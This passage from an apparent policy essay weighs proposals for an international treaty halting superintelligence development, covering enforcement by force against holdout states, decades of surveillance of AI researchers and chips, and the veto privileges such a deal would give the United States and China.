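History offers some support for using force against smaller states. The United States and Israel reportedly sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with a computer worm, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, without starting a nuclear war. There is less support for using force against powerful holdouts. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

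Members of MIRI's agreement would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but non-members would not have made that promise. Barrett and Dannenberg reject a similar assumption that countries won't retaliate against tariffs, because a penalized country usually wants to retaliate whatever it promised beforehand.

### Surveillance without end

MIRI's agreement might have to last for decades. Governments would track chips, interview researchers and follow where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of, but that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If training took so little computing power that home computers could do it, governments might have to monitor those too. Scher and colleagues find this morally undesirable and doubt that it would be possible.

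They accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think building superintelligence would be worse for freedom, because it could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks the danger is remote, since the surveillance would start at once.

Plan A aims to finish before a deal on AI breaks down, which Alexander expects to happen eventually. He points out that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the plan would allow a longer pause if alignment remained unsolved, so the plan could also end in lasting surveillance.

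### Rule by a few states

The NPT divides the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and countries that may not, and MIRI's draft would give the United States and China similar privileges. Each could veto any change to the rules, while other members could only make suggestions. Scher and colleagues defend a small council because it could act quickly, and they expect to add other powerful states. Under Plan A, other countries would have some input but no real vote.

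Other countries might accept this if they got enough in return, as most did with the NPT. The two leaders, the United States and China, are harder to satisfy. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Inspections can't resolve this conflict, because they only check whether a country is keeping to terms it has already accepted.

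Kokotajlo answers objections like Friedman's by arguing that the leader has its own reasons to hold back, because an uncontrolled AI endangers the country that builds it far more than a nuclear arsenal does. Even so, the plan puts the chance that something like it will happen at only 5 to 20%, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement doesn't yet exist.

If the United States and China agreed, their hold over the supply of chips would give most other countries a strong reason to join, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban did. But nobody has a comparable hold over the United States or China. If either refused to sign, the other could threaten it only with sabotage, a faster race or war.
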